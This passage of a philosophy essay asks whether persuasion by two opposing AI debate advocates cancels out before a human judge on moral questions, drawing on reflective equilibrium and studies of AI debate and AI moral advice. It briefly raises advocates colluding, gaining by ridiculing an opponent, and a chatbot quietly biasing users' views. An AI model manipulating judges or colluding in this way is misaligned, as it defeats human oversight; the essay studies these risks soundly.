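Other philosophers think an answer is right because someone would endorse it under good conditions. In ideal-observer theories, this is an imaginary person who knows all the relevant non-moral facts, is impartial and calm, and can vividly imagine what each option would be like for everyone affected. Persuading the judge doesn't change what this observer would approve of. These theories therefore affect the cancellation claim in much the same way as realism, and they have the same practical difficulty, since nobody can ask the observer.

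Things are different if the endorsement that counts comes from an improved version of the judge. On this view, what is valuable for you is what you would value if you knew more, thought more clearly and had enough time. This explains how people can be mistaken about what to value even if values don't exist independently of people. For example, someone who spends years raising money for a useless charity is making a mistake by their own standards.

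If an answer is right because the judge would endorse it after careful thought, persuasion can change which answer is right. Suppose a judge who read and thought alone for ten years would conclude that creating happy lives is fine. Instead the judge hears the debate, and the critic's point about consent influences them so much that ten years of reading and thinking would now lead to the opposite conclusion. For a realist, at least one of these conclusions is mistaken. If the judge's endorsement makes an answer right, the debate may have misled the judge, or it may have changed which answer is right for them.

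One could reply that the right answer is the one the judge, as they were before the debate, would have reached on reflection, but this depends on what kind of reflection is meant. Fully informed reflection presumably includes the best arguments on both sides, which makes it very like the debate, so who speaks first and what counts as manipulation matter again. A realist can define manipulation as persuasion that works whether or not it leads to the truth. That definition is circular here, because the right answer is defined as the result of reflection without manipulation.

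Perhaps we could discount any persuasion technique that would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. This would rule out flattery and repetition. But it would also cast doubt on much ordinary moral education, since children tend to absorb whatever values surround them. And it would not rule out misleading arguments that work for only one conclusion.

I think the more promising reply is that the details of how people ought to reflect often won't matter. Almost any reasonable way of improving people's knowledge and thinking would leave them opposed to torturing others for fun, so if a debate left the judge in favour of it, we could say the debate had gone wrong without settling those details. But reasonable ways of reflecting could easily lead to different answers about happy lives. In that case, there may be no settled merits for the judge to follow, even if the two sides' persuasion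 cancels out.

This view also makes having several judges less useful. Majority voting reduces errors when all the judges are looking for the same answer. If the right answer for each judge depends on that judge's own values, two judges who disagree may both be right, and outvoting one of them would not correct an error.

### Adjusting principles and judgments to each other

Reflective equilibrium is a method for reaching justified moral views, and people can use it whether or not they are moral realists. In the version John Rawls made famous, a person starts with *considered judgments*, which are judgments they make when they are reasonably well informed, aren't frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain from the result. The person then looks for principles that fit these judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person can revise either one.

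Suppose a judge believes that nobody has a duty to have children for the children's sake, and also accepts the principle that we should maximize total happiness. These beliefs conflict, because having a happy child would usually add to the total. The judge can give up either belief or qualify one of them, for example by limiting the principle to people who already exist.

A person reaches a *narrow* equilibrium by fitting principles to their initial judgments, with only minor changes. To reach a *wide* equilibrium, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant theories from other fields, and they can end up changing their mind completely. Returning the judge to the baseline resembles the narrow kind, which Rawls described but didn't recommend. Anyone who wants a wide equilibrium should want good arguments to change the judge's mind.

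Rawls doubted that anyone could consider every relevant moral principle and argument. Debate can help here, because two superhuman advocates could present far more of them than a person would find alone. But Rawls also accepted that the course of someone's reflection may affect their conclusion, so the advocates' choice of what to present, and when, could decide the outcome.

When two people reach different equilibria, T. M. Scanlon suggests finding the point where they diverged and asking who made the better decision there. Organisers could try this with two judges who had heard the same advocates in opposite orders. If neither judge's steps seem worse than the other's, Scanlon would accept that both conclusions may be equally justified. That is a reasonable view of moral disagreement, but it would do little to reassure someone whose conclusion depended on which advocate spoke first.

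Rawls also proposed setting aside judgments that people make hesitantly. This filter would work badly after superhuman persuasion, because a good persuader also makes people confident in their new judgments.

### Where the judge's starting view came from

The return-to-baseline reading avoids some of these difficulties because it only requires the judge to end where they began. But the judge's initial moral views also came from persuasion, by parents, teachers, religions, friends and books. The philosopher Catherine Elgin writes that what we accept is "fraught with idiosyncrasy and vulnerable to vagaries of history and personality".

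Returning people to their starting views preserves their errors as well as their insights. A judge in 1850 might be 90% sure that women shouldn't vote, and a judge today might be 98% sure that they should. If two opposing advocates cancel each other out, each judge keeps their view, and the procedure has worked equally well in both cases.

Richard Brandt raised a related objection to reflective equilibrium, that nobody has shown why a moral belief should be credible just because a person starts out with it. Szutta (2013), in *Metoda refleksyjnej równowagi. Część II*, defends the method against the charge that it only organizes beliefs produced by cultural conditioning and bias. Other defenders reply that a wide equilibrium tests starting beliefs against everything else a person has reason to believe. Someone who wants the judge simply to return to the baseline can't give that reply, because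 the starting beliefs are then never tested.

The baseline can also be unclear. Many people have never wondered whether creating a happy life is good, and the wording of the question may shape their first answer. If a judge has spent years talking to a chatbot that leans one way, that lean is already part of the baseline. A company could then influence a verdict without giving either advocate an advantage in the debate.

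Still, a starting view can deserve some authority because it is the judge's own. The judge has lived by it, may have to answer for acting on it, and has nowhere else to start from. Elgin accepts a presumption in favour of initial commitments that seem tenable. Without it, a person's beliefs might fit together only because the person had ignored whatever didn't fit. Michael DePaul gives initial judgments no priority, which allows for a complete moral conversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports broad agreement that later judgments can override initial ones.

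It seems right to me that a judge should want good reasons before changing their mind. But this presumption supports much less than a return to baseline, in which the judge keeps their original view even when the reasons for changing it are good. A view the judge adopts after understanding the reasons for it is also their own. The presumption also offers little protection by itself. A judge who is 97% sure of something has log-odds of about 3.5, which a single push of 18 would overwhelm.

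### The assumptions on three kinds of question

How well the four assumptions hold for a moral question depends on whether the advocates disagree about facts, trade-offs between values they share, or basic moral theory. Suppose a city is deciding whether to lower its speed limit. If both advocates agree that the change is worth making as long as it prevents five deaths a year, and dispute only whether it would, they disagree about a fact. If they agree that it would prevent five deaths a year and add ten minutes to everyone's daily travel, but disagree about whether that is worthwhile, they disagree about a trade-off. The happy-lives question is about basic moral theory, because the advocates disagree about whether creating a good life counts as a benefit at all.

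| Assumption | Disputed facts | Trade-offs between accepted values | Basic theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal capability gives equal effect | Plausible if both sides must use evidence the judge can check | Doubtful, because one value may be easier to make vivid | Untestable, because nobody can separate skill from merits |
| Opposite effects add and subtract | Doubtful, because a reply can take away more than the other side gained | Plausible if the judge hears both sides together | Doubtful, because arguments overlap and may share a premise |
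| Interests are fully opposed | Plausible, because collusion should cause errors on questions with known answers | Plausible if the advocates care only about winning | Untestable, because there are no agreed answers that would expose a shared goal |
| The judge adds up the pushes | Doubtful, because judges average and order matters | Doubtful, because judges give grave wrongs extra weight | Doubtful, because an argument can change the judge's standards |

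The untestable entries apply to the merits-only reading. Researchers could measure whether two advocates move people equally far on the happy-lives question, which is enough to test whether people return to baseline, but they can't measure how much of each shift came from the advocate's skill. For trade-offs, they could at least use lopsided cases, such as a one-second delay against fifty deaths, and check that the advocate for the absurd answer nearly always loses. Easy cases help less with basic theory, because the serious theories mostly agree about them.

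The adding assumption does better for trade-offs than for facts. In the framing experiment on urban growth, strong opposing messages offset each other, whereas the misleading climate message had a larger effect when presented alongside the true claim it disputed than on its own.

In basic moral theory, arguments can overlap so that adding them is a mistake. Suppose the critic appeals to the judgment that it would be wrong to create a miserable child, though nobody has a duty to create a happy one. The critic then uses this judgment to derive a theory that preventing suffering matters and creating happiness doesn't, and presents the theory as a further reason against having children. If the theory has no other support, a judge who adds the two arguments counts one judgment twice. To prevent this, the philosopher Norman Daniels proposed that a background theory must draw at least part of its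 support from judgments other than those that already support the principle in question.

In disputes about basic moral theory, fully opposed advocates also have no fact to reveal. The assumption that each argument moves the judge by a fixed amount, and that these amounts add up, is hardest to satisfy here. A judge who comes to believe that consent matters more than welfare will reassess the arguments about welfare that they have already heard, so the effect of those arguments isn't fixed.

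Most real disputes mix factual and moral questions. The happy-lives debate includes factual questions such as how many people are glad to be alive and how far we can trust what they say about it. Organisers could separate these out and settle them first, but the verdict would still depend on the moral questions, for which the assumptions are weakest.

### Debates about disputed facts

The best direct evidence on AI debate before people with strong opinions concerns facts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These people judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. All 121 claims were factual, with an answer that experts had checked against scientific articles. (Rahman and colleagues also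 used climate claims, again factual, but only with AI judges.)

In 448 debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing reference sources, and the judge could question them. In another 448 sessions, one copy argued for an answer chosen at random. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With only one copy arguing, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

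Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The single adviser lowered it by about 7 points for mainstream judges and raised it by 5 for sceptical ones. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was 15 points for mainstream judges and 5 points for sceptical judges, though the advantage for sceptical judges wasn't statistically significant.

Hearing from an opponent protected many judges from being misled. When a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer, half of the judges who had started out right switched to it. In the debates, where each adviser faced an opponent, only 15% of the judges who had started out right switched, by my calculation from the published percentages.

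The same figures imply that judges changed their answer in 117 of the 448 debates, 74 times to the right answer and 43 times to the wrong one. So the debates didn't simply return people to their starting views. On balance the merits helped, but more than a third of the changes were mistakes. Rahman and colleagues could identify those mistakes because they had the answers, which nobody could do in a debate about basic moral theory.

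The experiment included no moral questions, such as whether a government may require people to wear cloth masks. Whether those masks block fewer viruses is a separate, factual question. The experiment also can't show whether the effects of the two sides add up, because it didn't reassess any judges who had heard no arguments. It used GPT-4o, which is far from the most persuasive AI now available.

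### Advice about everyday moral conflicts

The merits-only reading requires people to respond to moral reasons, not just to the fact that an AI recommends something. Landes, Francis and Everett tested this in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), which reports three studies of British participants using everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one conflict, someone agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants rated what the person should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the unselfish one.

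In the first study, 189 people read four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read unselfish advice. It made no significant difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a human with a doctorate in philosophy, even though participants rated the human as more reliable.

In the second study, 490 participants gave an answer to a dilemma before talking to an AI. The AI first gave half of them useful advice on other problems and gave the rest nonsense, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of a project. Both groups then read the same sensible advice about the dilemma. The earlier nonsense greatly lowered people's opinion of the AI but didn't significantly reduce its influence.

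Selfish advice moved people about 18 points and unselfish advice 6 to 11, according to the researchers' statistical model. If those effects added, someone who heard both would end up more selfish than they began, although the same AI wrote both pieces of advice. Unselfish advice may have had a smaller effect because people had less room to move in that direction. In the third study, which used the same kind of dilemma, participants started about halfway between the middle of the scale and the unselfish end. People trusted the AI less when it gave selfish advice, even though that advice moved them further.

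In the third study, an AI gave 663 people selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The version without reasons recommended selling to the higher bidder and then restated the dilemma at length. The absurd version mentioned sentient laptops and fortune-telling squirrels. Advice without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and good reasons did not produce a significantly larger shift. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from it. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation unless something about it looks obviously wrong.

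This conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points with good reasons, compared with 7 without any. The researchers planned the study to detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation in the final ratings, which is nearly 9 points here, so it could have missed a real difference of 3. However, Landes and colleagues report that Krügel and two co-authors also found, in a dilemma about sacrificing someone, that adding a justification made no difference.

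If people respond mostly to the recommendation, two opposed recommendations might cancel, and the judge would then decide based on the reasons. Or the reasons might have so little effect that the judge stays at the baseline. The studies can't distinguish these possibilities because each participant heard from only one adviser. They do suggest that an advocate could gain more by making its opponent's reasons look ridiculous than by improving its own. But the researchers hadn't predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, and they treat that result cautiously.

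Asking judges whether they weighed the reasons wouldn't be enough to establish whether they did. Participants who read good reasons were more likely than those who read none to say the advice had made them rethink their answer, but their answers didn't move significantly further.

The dilemmas were mostly trade-offs between values that people already accept, and nobody had to decide whether keeping a promise matters. The advice was only four sentences long, and the researchers didn't measure whether its effects lasted.

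### Tools for deeper disagreements

Some recent work drops cancellation as a goal for deeper disagreements. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss disputes such as abortion and immigration, where opposing positions can each rest on coherent values and become part of people's identities. They argue that such disputes often have no principled middle ground, so a user's move towards the middle of a scale shouldn't count as a success for the tool. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to the AI.

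The CONSIDER prototype is meant to help people understand their own values by having an AI argue against their position. The user picks a specific issue, and one AI helps them state their position and the values behind it. Another AI writes a profile of someone who disagrees, including that person's core values and non-negotiable commitments. A third argues with the user as that person, and others analyse the conversation afterwards.

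Writing the profile beforehand is meant to stop the opponent from drifting towards the user's wording and assumptions. Doing the same in a two-advocate debate would make it harder for an advocate to adopt its opponent's premises unnoticed. The arguing AI also tries to separate factual disputes from conflicts of values, which would help organisers work out which parts of a moral question they can check. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that people in these disputes often also disagree about what counts as trustworthy evidence, so even the factual parts may be hard to settle.

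CONSIDER has only one AI advocate, and the user defends the other side, so it can't test whether two AIs offset each other. Its designers list several risks that would also apply to debates. The AI may present a narrow range of moral views while appearing to offer variety, and being challenged may make people more attached to their existing beliefs. Users may also come to rely on the AI to put their values into words. Sixteen experts tried the prototype in February 2026 and helped identify these risks, but the researchers have not yet measured whether it helps people understand their own values.
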